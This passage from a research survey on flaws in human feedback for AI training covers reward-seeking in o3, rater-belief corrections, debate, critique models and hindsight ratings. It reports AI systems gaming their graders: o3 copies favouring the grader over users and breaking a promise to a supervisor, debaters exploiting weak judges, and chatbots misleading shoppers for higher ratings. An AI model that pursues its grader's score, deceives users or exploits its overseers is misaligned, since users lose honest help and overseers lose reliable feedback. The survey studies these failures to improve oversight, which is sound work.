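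The average gap across 14 coding evaluations grew during o3's training, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The model had therefore become more sensitive to its grader specifically, rather than to authorities in general.

Another test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, though it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version that had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty broke the promise 87% of the time. A copy that had learned the reverse broke it 9% of the time. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Both sets of documents made the early version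 more honest than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. That complicates comparisons with the original model, but it doesn't explain why the two late copies differed so much.

The team also tried the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right party each time in short Python tasks. The gap for one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 points in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. These checks make it more likely that the method measures what the team intended.

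Other models may develop differently. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on automatically checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. One project on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it's a reason not to assume that all such training makes a model reward-seeking.

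These experiments provide less evidence about human raters than about graders. Bronson Schoen, one of the o3 study's authors, agrees that the grader these models reason about is not a human who approves or disapproves. In some of the coding tests, the models favored the grader over human users. In preference-based training, the grader would normally be a reward model, so a reward-seeking policy might pursue its score instead of human approval. Those targets differ wherever the reward model mispredicts the raters. Højmark and colleagues also suggest that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but rely on habits that satisfy users in ordinary chat. A model with such habits can earn high ratings without any concept of a rater or a reward.

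### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A strategy that works in many tasks gets more practice than one that works in only one. Suppose a model makes a million attempts during training, spread evenly over a number of tasks. In each task, it tries a useful trick specific to that task in one of every 100 attempts, and tries to work out what the grader wants in one of every 10,000. Either strategy earns a reward whenever the model uses it. Before training changes these rates, the model would earn the following number of rewards for each strategy.

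| Number of tasks | Rewards for each task's own trick | Rewards for working out what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

With more than 100 tasks, the general strategy gets more reinforcement than any single trick, even though it began 100 times rarer. If it began 1,000 times rarer, the crossover would come at 1,000 tasks. The example in the table assumes that skill at reading the grader carries over perfectly between tasks and that tricks don't carry over at all. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in a more detailed toy model, where the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied training must be for it to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

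*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a general framework for such effects, called trait selection decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several training set-ups and models. Most arguments about how training changes a model's traits are still qualitative, so such measurements could help researchers test ideas like the one about variety.

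Doing what the developers intended and doing what the grader rewards both work across environments, so training in varied environments doesn't by itself favour the grader over the intended standard. It weakens narrow tricks relative to both strategies. Which strategy does better depends on how common each was at the start and on the cases where the grader rewards something the developers didn't want.

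Human raters could produce the same effect if they share a bias across subjects. Raters who like a confident tone will reward it in answers about medicine, law and history, but the knowledge needed to answer correctly differs by subject. A policy might therefore learn the tone faster than the facts, even if it has no concept of a rater. Developers could adapt the o3 experiment to test whether a policy pursues raters' approval itself. They would train two copies of a chat model on documents that give opposite accounts of what paid raters like and what the developers want, then see whose preferences each copy follows.

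## Correcting for a model of the rater

Developers who know how a rater goes wrong can keep the ratings and change how they interpret them. Shapira and colleagues derived a simple correction, a penalty on agreement. If raters give flattery an extra point, developers subtract that point. More ambitious methods start from a description of the rater and derive the correction during training.

Lang and colleagues tried this correction on their CUDA and NumPy examples, in which a rater sees only a log of what an agent did. For each log, they listed what the rater thought might have happened and averaged the candidate rewards over those possibilities, rather than fitting a reward model as if the rater had seen everything. Training adjusted the rewards until the averages predicted the rater's choices, and the agent then pursued the rewards themselves. The researchers simulated the rater and gave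 the learner the rater's beliefs and the exact probability of every choice.

| Example | Installation works | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary training | Training with known beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Tries and logs errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries and logs errors | Stops after drivers | Stops after drivers |
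| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Default command | Default command |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose command | Default command | Default command |

Ordinary training picked the wrong policy in all four cases, and knowing the rater's beliefs fixed three of them. The remaining failure comes from ambiguity that persists even when those beliefs are known perfectly. In the CUDA example, the choices determine only the average of the rewards for success with errors logged and success with errors discarded, and a slight difference between the two learned rewards is enough to mislead the agent. If the learner assigns them 9.4 and 10.6 instead of 10 each, hiding errors seems to be worth 3.3 on average and logging them 3.2.

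The other CUDA case has the same kind of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck, but the odds were good. When the installation works only 10% of the time, the learner would have to value a successful installation at more than 45 points to prefer trying over stopping. If it had the other rewards right, it could divide the average very unevenly and still stop.

### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

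Real developers would know a rater's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. If G is the list of true values, G̃ the inferred list and ρ a limit on the size of the error in the belief table, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

The bars measure the overall size of a list, and Q is a number that depends on the rater's true beliefs. The theorem holds if ρ is small enough and the ratings determine the values completely when the beliefs are known exactly. The second condition rules out the CUDA example. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the values whose apparent returns, under the assumed beliefs, come closest to the rater's real ones. A similar bound then holds for the value that the resulting policy loses.

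The NumPy example shows when Q can be large. With a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log means success, the correct calculation gave a quiet installation a value of 6. Developers who assume 85% will instead solve 5.5 = 0.85x + 0.15 and get 6.3, which is close enough. But a rater who is only 10% sure gives the silent log 1.5, and developers who assume 15% get 4.3. That is less than the 5 they would infer for a verbose installation, so the agent chooses the verbose one. The same five-point mistake causes a much larger error in the second case because the rating of a rater who doubts that a silent log means success depends little on the value of a quiet installation.

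Developers could calculate a perfectly rational rater's beliefs from how the software behaves and what the rater expects the agent to do, but they would have to know those expectations. Lang and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict beliefs, which would need data such as raters' own accounts of what they think happened. Either way, the information comes from outside the ratings, so the method doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that choices alone can't separate a person's values from their errors. The method also corrects only mistaken beliefs. If a rater understands exactly what happened and still chooses badly, the learner will treat the choice as reflecting the rater's values.

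### Crediting praise to what the rater believed

Lang and Forré work out the correction for beliefs about features, the properties of an output that matter to the rater. Each feature f has a value R(f), which developers want to learn. An output s has the feature to a true strength λ(s, f), while a rater who sees o believes that its strength is ε(o, f). The output's true value and the rater's judgement are then

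G(s) = Σ λ(s, f) · R(f)

G_obs(o) = Σ ε(o, f) · R(f)

with both sums over all features. The same R appears in both, so developers can learn it from the ratings with the believed strengths and then apply it to the true ones.

In the robot-hand example, ordinary training credits the rater's 0.9 to hovering. With grasping and hovering as the two features, developers who know that the rater was 90% sure of a grasp can write instead

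0.9 = 0.9 · R(grasp) + 0.1 · R(hover)

One clip isn't enough to determine what each action is worth, because a grasp worth 0 and a hover worth 9 would also fit. Suppose a second clip, filmed from the side, clearly shows the hand hovering, and the rater gives it 0. Hovering is then worth 0 and grasping is worth 1. The praise for the first clip is credited to grasping, and the hand earns nothing for hovering, even though the rater still approves of hovering clips like the first.

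Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the model and the ratings together determine the value of every output. A model is complete whenever developers can build the true feature strengths of every possible output by adding and subtracting multiples of the believed strengths in the outputs that the rater judged. In their example, a child called Alice rates four stories and has correct beliefs about them.

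| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting story 2 twice from story 4 leaves one unit of non-linear storytelling, which must be worth 4 − 2 = 2. Moral lessons are then worth −1, rule-breaking −2 and scariness 1. Four ratings are enough to predict Alice's opinion of any story, provided nothing else matters to her and the values simply add up. Prior knowledge can replace some ratings. If developers knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, they wouldn't need story 3.

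The calculation fails if the rater never notices a feature. In another of their examples, a rater judges programs and misses the security vulnerability in the only program that has one. The believed strength of "vulnerability" is then zero everywhere, so any value for it fits the ratings, including a positive one that would reward insecure code. Adding one program in which the rater does spot a vulnerability solves the problem, even if they still miss the first vulnerability. A false alarm would work equally well, because developers only need to see how the rater reacts when they believe a program has a vulnerability. The ratings therefore don't have to be accurate, but the rater must at some point think they have seen each kind of fault the system might produce.

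Correcting for a model of the rater also demands a lot of the developers. They must know that the program is vulnerable and that the rater thought it was safe, and they can learn from the ratings only how much the rater minds vulnerabilities. Lang and Forré point out that a belief model could even have a single feature, "goodness". To specify its true strength in every output, developers would already have to know the intended standard, so a belief model is useful only if it is easier to specify than the standard.

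Ratings alone cannot establish which model of the rater's beliefs is right. A rater who prefers a confident but wrong medical answer may think it is correct, or may see the error and value confidence anyway. These two models lead to opposite corrections, and choosing between them requires outside knowledge of what the rater believed.

### Models that need not be exact

Developers don't have a list of the features in a rater's head, and they may not need one. In Lang and Forré's terms, a belief model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of output values and ratings that the true model allows. They prove that if a covering model is also complete, any feature values that reproduce the ratings will give every output its correct value. A model is guaranteed to cover the true one if some linear translation from the developers' features to the rater's works for both true and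 believed strengths, even if nobody knows what that translation is.

The worked example has a robot hand and a button on a grid of four squares. The rater wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care which way round the scene is. The developers' model distinguishes all 16 arrangements of hand and button but gives the same value to arrangements that are rotations or reflections of one another. This model covers the rater's model and is complete. Without the rule about rotations and reflections, it would still cover the rater's model but would not be complete, because the rater sees the grid from one side and can't tell some arrangements from their mirror images. Adding a point to the value of one such arrangement and subtracting a point from its mirror image would leave every rating unchanged.

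There is therefore a trade-off between covering and completeness. A model with more features and fewer restrictions is more likely to be able to represent how the rater sees things, but it always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and often more.

Lang and Forré propose taking features from inside a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. For the robot hand, developers would feed the rater's camera footage into such a model and record its internal activations. They would then fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the rating. To score the policy, they would feed in the full record of where the hand and the ball were, and apply the same weights to the new activations. If missing information is the rater's only problem, this differs from ordinary reward modelling only in that the reward model's input is limited to what the rater saw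 while it learns from ratings.

Interpretability research gives the proposal some support. Sparse autoencoders, which decompose a model's activations, use a linear map to find many features that people can understand. A linear translation into a rater's features might therefore exist, at least for a model capable enough to recognise everything the rater cares about.

A rater who sees everything but misunderstands it is harder to correct for, because the model's activations would have to contain the same misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it that might share the rater's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and the evidence they cite is mixed. Researchers can sometimes read the truth from a model's activations while the model is stating a falsehood,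 so a prompt might change what the model writes but not its activations. But a model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments developed activations that predict human brain activity during the same task.

Lang and Forré report no test of the proposal, but they recommend starting with simulated raters whose beliefs are known. There are at least two practical obstacles. First, if the possible outputs use 4,000 independent directions in the model's activations, completeness requires ratings of at least 4,000 suitably different outputs. Second, comparisons determine ratings only up to a constant. That constant is harmless if the total activation is the same for every input, but in a real model the total varies, so the constant can become an error that favours some outputs over others.

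In this proposal, knowledge of the rater would come mostly from pretraining, since people have written a great deal about what they notice and overlook. The developers also assume that a prompt or an early version reproduces this particular rater's blind spots. A good fit to the ratings wouldn't confirm this assumption, because a wrong model of the rater's beliefs can fit them perfectly.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

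Evaluation-conditioned training leaves the correction to the model being trained. Harris and colleagues add to each training example a description of the evaluator whose standard it reflects. When the model is later used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model has learned how a good answer depends on the evaluator, and can work out from its general knowledge what the better one would want.

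The researchers tested the method on the slanted political articles that had made a Llama model partisan. Each article followed one of four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. In one version of the training, the prompt named the correct profile. In another, they shuffled the profiles, so the labels were usually wrong. They then asked the models to write under the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training, and an AI judge graded the answers to 1,350 new pairs of prompts.

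| Training | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Articles without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Articles with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Articles with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

Correct labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost by training on the articles. Shuffled labels made no difference, so the extra words in the prompt can't explain the gain. The original model was still more even-handed, so it was the better choice for anyone who wanted only balanced writing. The method is meant for flawed data that also teach something the developers need. This experiment didn't include such a skill, although refusals did become rarer. The articles and the grades also came from two closely related Claude models, which may have inflated the results.

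In the arithmetic experiment, the reward for accepting a user's wrong sum depended on how suggestible the evaluator was, and a label gave the level of suggestibility. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, lower than any value the model had seen. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% when trained without labels and 47.6% when trained with shuffled ones. Accuracy was 73.8% with correct labels and 51.5% without labels.

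These figures are averages over nine runs, of which six learned to follow the label and three kept the model's original tendency to agree. Harris and colleagues don't report a way to tell in advance which runs will fail, though a developer could find out afterwards by testing each one on sums with known answers.

The arithmetic result is also less surprising than it looks, because the evaluator already rewarded the truth whenever accepting a wrong sum earned less than rejecting it. If the amounts were evenly spread, this happened in half of the training examples, and the model could identify that half from the label. So the experiment shows that labels can help a model separate good feedback from bad, but its evaluators had no bias in common. The political experiment is a better test in this respect because none of its articles was balanced. But the slants lay on both sides of the target,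 so a model could reach the middle by interpolating between them.

This method requires developers to know each evaluator's fault well enough to describe it. Harris and colleagues knew the faults because they had created them. With human raters, developers would have to measure the faults, for example by checking how often each rater approves answers already known to be false. This again requires evidence from outside the ratings, and developers cannot label a bias they have not noticed. The final step also depends on how the model represents an ideal evaluator. Its output might be what such an evaluator would endorse, or only what people would expect such an evaluator to endorse.

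The method may also have a side effect. It trains a model to adapt its behaviour to whoever is grading it, and Højmark and colleagues found a similar tendency growing during o3's training. A model that had learned this thoroughly might ignore the label if other clues suggested that its real evaluator was lenient. Neither experiment tested for this.

### Training against a range of possible raters

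Developers who don't know what errors their raters make may still be able to put a limit on how large those errors are. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) consider every rater whose probability of choosing an answer is within ρ of the observed probability, for every pair of answers. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst-case rater in this set.

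The worst case has a simple form. For a given pair, the training loss changes in a straight line as the choice probability changes, so the worst rater is always at one end of the permitted range. Working this out gives

worst-case loss = ordinary loss + ρ · β · (average of |h|)

where h is how much training has changed the log odds between two answers, and β is the usual weight that ties the policy to its starting model. Guarding against the worst rater therefore amounts to a penalty for departing from the starting model's preferences.

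For a pair considered on its own, the penalty cancels any majority of up to 50% plus ρ. If 73% of raters prefer a flattering answer, a ρ of 23 percentage points stops training from favouring it. The same ρ stops training from favouring any real improvement that 73% of raters or fewer prefer, because ρ specifies the size of the possible error but not its direction.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a small synthetic problem with 12 candidate answers per prompt. The observed rater favoured a stylistic feature by up to 7.5 percentage points when it conflicted with true quality. Robust training lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932, while the loss under an unbiased rater rose from 0.6923 to 0.6931. A policy that never changes has a loss of log 2, or 0.6931, whatever the raters prefer. The average change in log odds fell from 0.49 to 0.0025, so the method limited the worst-case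 loss mostly by keeping the policy close to where it started. A well-chosen ordinary KL penalty did almost as well, with a worst-case loss of 0.6933.

Worst-case results were best when ρ equaled the true size of the bias, which the researchers knew because they had built it in. When they instead required the policy's true quality to stay within 0.001 of what ordinary training achieved, the largest acceptable ρ on their grid was only 2.5% of the bias's true size. Choosing ρ requires much less information than specifying a full belief model, but it can't be determined from the ratings either. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on validation tests, on how much risk the application can bear, or on how often raters disagree. Using disagreement is risky because raters who share a bias tend to agree, which could lead developers to choose a small ρ when they need a large one.

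## Giving raters more to judge by

Developers can also try to improve the ratings themselves. The students who had ten minutes to check a program might have recognised its fault if someone had pointed them to the right line. Developers can help raters this way without a model of their errors, but the help usually comes from another AI system, which also makes errors.

### AI-written critiques

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and lists the answer's faults. It can help raters because confirming a fault is often easier than finding one.

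In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries. Raters then looked for faults in new summaries, alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques to choose from. With the critiques, they found about 50% more faults. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model-written summaries when they had this help, up from 54% when they worked alone.

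Raters who believed whatever the critic said would also have reported more faults, so the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden fault. Raters found the planted fault 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic's help. The people who had planted the faults judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid, and 71% of the assisted ones. Assisted raters wrote more critiques of both kinds, though. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the published averages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

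The critic could often detect that an answer was flawed but not write a critique that identified the flaw, and raters couldn't make up for this. The gap between detecting flaws and identifying them in a critique didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained with RLHF to critique computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as a code reviewer would. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code to provide the training signal. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that had found it from one that only sounded expert. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in the team's automated tests.

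CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also invented more bugs than people did. When contractors deleted or edited comments in CriticGPT's drafts, the resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the critiques contractors wrote alone.

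The researchers could make critiques longer to catch more real bugs, but this also produced more false alarms. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. They also didn't train a policy on the assisted ratings, and they warned that a critic could remove some human biases while introducing consistent new ones.

CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". For 24% of the answers it flagged, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

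### When raters copy the assistant

In newer studies the assistant often gives its own verdict, and raters tend to adopt it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

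The researchers looked most closely at 280 sentences on which the assistant had little confidence. When the assistant's verdict was correct, raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, so the evidence did not lower their accuracy. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than unaided raters.

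Showing raters evidence no longer made a measurable difference after the same pool of raters had practised and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the whole output, including the verdict and the assistant's confidence, now made them less accurate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same problem on a wider range of tasks, such as spotting deception and judging whether an agent's plan was safe. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. In one condition, a Claude Sonnet model offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. Majority verdicts were right 61.7% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it.

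When the model ranked a wrong answer first, raters who picked from its list rarely chose a correct answer lower down. On a test of deception, they did so in only 11% of the cases where the list contained a correct answer. They didn't know which answer the model had ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer and its explanation may have been more convincing.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions doesn't establish cause and effect. The assistants also had no web search, while the models that supplied the comparison answers had it on two of the eight datasets. But the pattern matches Jain and colleagues' result. It matters more for training than the small change in overall accuracy, because a rater who repeats the model's mistakes gives developers no signal for correcting them.

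### Debate

Debate gives the judge a case for each side. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, a person who knows less than either decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed the method in 2018, argued that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false conclusion must depend on a false claim or a bad inference, and the honest debater needs to expose only one such flaw.

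*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A model writes a large software change and argues that it works. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing its steps on that input. The opponent disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system uses a different version. The judge now has to check only a version number and doesn't need to read the rest of the code.

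If the opponent can always tell which half of an argument contains the mistake, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps down to one. But the opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it arose in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that x has a factor, but not what the factor is. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain one, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but finding it means factoring x, which could take far too long. An honest opponent who guesses has a one in ten chance of choosing the right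 range. After three rounds, the chance of having guessed right every time is one in a thousand, so the dishonest debater nearly always wins.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocol, a prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains the size of the error, and otherwise it loses that amount. Each challenged estimate is checked against the estimator's probabilities in the next round, until a person judges the last and smallest claim.

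In the example, an estimator who knows only that x has a factor can give each range a 90% chance of being empty. The prover might choose a range and argue that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the range is empty and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it contains the factor and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover can't profit from a mistake that neither side can find, and the estimator's overall judgement that x is not prime stands.

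The protocol's cost is that some correct arguments lose as well. An honest prover can count on winning only if it can answer its own subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the following holds for any error rate ε:

if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε

With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. An estimator with enough computing power can hold any prover's average payoff to at most

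(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

This second guarantee doesn't need stability, so the protocol rejects fragile arguments whether they are true or false. (An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.)

If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/256, or about 0.004, so η has to be even smaller. The computation the estimator needs grows with 1/η², so reducing η from 0.1 to 0.001 increases it 10,000 times. It also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step. The theorem assumes the final human judgement is correct, so it doesn't cover a judge who is biased about even the smallest question.

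### Debates with human judges

Trials of debate with human judges have given mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review earlier trials in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long passages. In a later trial, where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, debate did better than a single adviser. When the debaters had no private text and the judge was a weaker AI model, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Some of debate's benefit may therefore come from the evidence it passes to the judge.

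Carro and colleagues ran a trial in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the human judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Judges chose a claim before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single copy of the model argued for one claim, which was false half the time, and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy in this group went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

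The debate group improved significantly, but only from well below chance to less than eight percentage points above it. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the comparison group's, but the published percentages imply groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, so random variation could easily explain that difference. Pooling judges looked more promising. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not help.

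Judges with strong opinions can still be fairly accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people with prior beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. But when Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers one argument for each verdict, the fact-checkers were no more accurate than without help.

A debate should also lead people to more accurate answers than trusting the model would. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a chatbot was right most of the time and had them use it to answer questions on law, medicine and an artificial language. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to it, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. The half who had first read arguments for both answers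 were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In a second study, people who researched the system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

In most of these trials, the debaters were not models trained to win. Training could make honest debaters better at exposing mistakes, or dishonest ones better at exploiting the judge. Carro and colleagues cite early evidence for both. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, while Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debaters also learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate worked best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but success fell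 in every game as the supervised system became stronger.

### Checking a task in parts

In a debate, the debaters' choices determine which small part of a task a person checks. Developers can instead divide the task in advance and have raters check all of it, piece by piece. A rater who can't review a large program in ten minutes may be able to review one function.

Combining ratings of the parts gives a sound rating of the whole only if raters can judge each part and the parts cover everything that matters, including how they fit together. For example, two functions can each pass review even though one returns a distance in miles and the other expects kilometres. McAleese and colleagues note a similar gap in their tests, which did not examine bugs spread across many lines of a program.

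The rule for combining the parts also determines how much small errors matter, and the stability condition from debate measures this. An argument with 20 steps that fails if any one of them is wrong has a ρ of 20, so if raters misjudge each step 1% of the time, they may misjudge the whole argument up to 20% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a conclusion that depends on a majority of the evidence. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. The same 1% error rate leads to a wrong conclusion at most 4% of the time, even if the errors tend to occur together. It is therefore safer for raters to check a task in parts when it divides into many overlapping pieces of evidence than when it is a long chain of reasoning.

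Shi and colleagues tested dividing tasks into subtasks with human raters. A Gemini model split each task, suggested answers to the subtasks it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The model left raters little to work out. On questions about cultural knowledge, it had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. The experiment was therefore more a test of showing raters suggested answers than of dividing the work, and a version in which raters answered every subtask unaided might do better.

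### Rating after the outcome

Some faults in an answer become obvious only after someone has acted on it, as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study found after their purchases. The chatbot that served them better was trained with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which raters judge an answer only after seeing what happened when someone acted on it.

The method simulates outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and exposing people to bad ones could be unethical. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A second model, called the world model, then simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the user's requirement. The rater sees this result before comparing two interactions. Training then proceeds as usual, by RLHF or DPO.

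Formally, both kinds of feedback estimate the value of what will happen to the user. An immediate rating averages over the futures the user expects after the conversation, and the chatbot can change those expectations. A hindsight rating instead averages over the futures the world model predicts, so if the world model isn't given the chatbot's claims, the chatbot can't raise its rating by making the user too optimistic.

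Suppose a suitable product is worth 1 to a shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. No product in the shop has the feature the shopper needs, but the chatbot claims that one does, and the shopper is 80% sure the claim is true. Buying that product seems to be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so an immediate rating favours the lie over an honest answer that leads to no purchase. A rating made in hindsight favours the honest answer, because the lie turns out to be worth −1 and the honest answer 0.

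In Liang and colleagues' simulations, training on immediate ratings raised users' satisfaction while the true value of their purchases fell below zero, whereas training on hindsight ratings raised both. The study with human shoppers confirmed the advantage of hindsight ratings. In that study, people's first ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot also correlated with the value they later received.

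Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks, even though the models had trained only on shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, the original model scored 0.44 on average. The average rose to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, acting as both rater and world model, produced all of the training feedback in these experiments. Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a table of product features determines whether a purchase was a success. No such table exists for the effects of medical advice or of a program that a company will run for years. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model gives the chatbot no reason to mislead users, since the model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells them. But hindsight ratings will still reward the chatbot for recommending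 whatever the world model overrates, such as a treatment it wrongly predicts will work.

### Errors that the rater and the assistant share

Raters may lack evidence, skill or time, and the methods help with different shortages.

| Method | What it can supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques | Skill and time, by pointing to faults that a rater can confirm | The critic misses a fault or invents one that the rater can't check |
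| Evidence without a verdict | Evidence, and the time to find it | The rater misreads it |
| Debate | Skill, and evidence if the debaters can quote it | The judge is biased about the final point, or a true argument is fragile |
| Checking in parts | Time, and skill if each part is simple enough | The fault lies in how the parts fit together |
| Hindsight | Evidence about consequences | The simulation is wrong |

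None of these methods removes a bias that the rater and the assistant share. Suppose a rater misses 40% of faults and a critic misses 30%. If they miss faults independently, only 12% get past both. If the rater misses every fault that the critic misses, 30% get past both. Training on the assisted ratings will then favour the faults that both miss, just as training on unaided ratings favours faults that raters can't see.

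Assistance can itself increase the overlap between raters' errors and the assistant's. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions. When Sonnet suggested candidate answers, that share fell to about 7%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it can hide this loss. Developers can detect the loss by testing raters, with and without the assistant's help, on questions with known answers that the assistant gets wrong.

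Some of the assistant's errors overlap with the raters' before it gives any advice. A critic trained on human rankings may learn to overlook the confident tone that raters like, and two debaters who both benefit from that tone have little reason to object to it. CriticGPT's planted bugs offered some protection, because the contractors who ranked its critiques knew what was wrong with the code from having inserted the bug, not from judging the code better.

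## Using evidence other than ratings

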